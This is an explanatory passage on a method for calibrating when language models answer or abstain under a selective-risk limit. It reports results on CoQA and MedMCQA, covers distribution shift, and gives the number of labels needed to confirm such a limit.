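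For systems that give one answer or refuse, *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) turns the limit on selective risk into a running total. If the limit is 15 percent, each correct answer subtracts 0.15 and each wrong answer adds 0.85. The total is zero or less exactly when at most 15 percent of the answers are wrong.

A stricter cutoff can move this total in either direction, because it removes correct answers as well as wrong ones. Conformal risk control, a standard method for limiting an expected loss, guarantees its limit for finite samples only if tightening the cutoff always moves the loss in the same direction. Lin and Dong therefore require the average of these amounts over all calibration questions, plus a small safety margin, to be zero or less at the chosen cutoff and at every stricter candidate. They then take the least strict cutoff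 that passes. The candidates must exclude the very strictest cutoffs, which allow too few answers to offset the margin. Their guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the number of labelled questions grows.

They tested the method on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with an error limit of 15 percent. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the method answered 46.2 percent of questions with an average error rate of 14.3 percent. On MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, it answered 58.7 percent with an average error rate of 13.8 percent. A more cautious method based on confidence bounds answered 6 to 7 percentage points fewer questions. An average just under the limit doesn't show how often a single calibration would exceed it.

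These results are weak evidence about a new mix of questions. If the odds that a CoQA question is unknown doubled and nothing else changed, the error rate would rise from 14.3 to 25 percent. If the developers knew the new base rate, they could meet the error limit again by reweighting their old labelled questions to match it. If the scores had changed too, they would need labels from the new questions.

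Confirming a limit on selective risk takes more labels than placing a cutoff. Suppose developers fix a cutoff and check a random sample of the answers it lets through. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of all such answers are wrong, they must check 59 and find no mistakes. If they allow for one mistake, they need 93 answers. For a limit of 1 percent, they need 299 with no mistakes.
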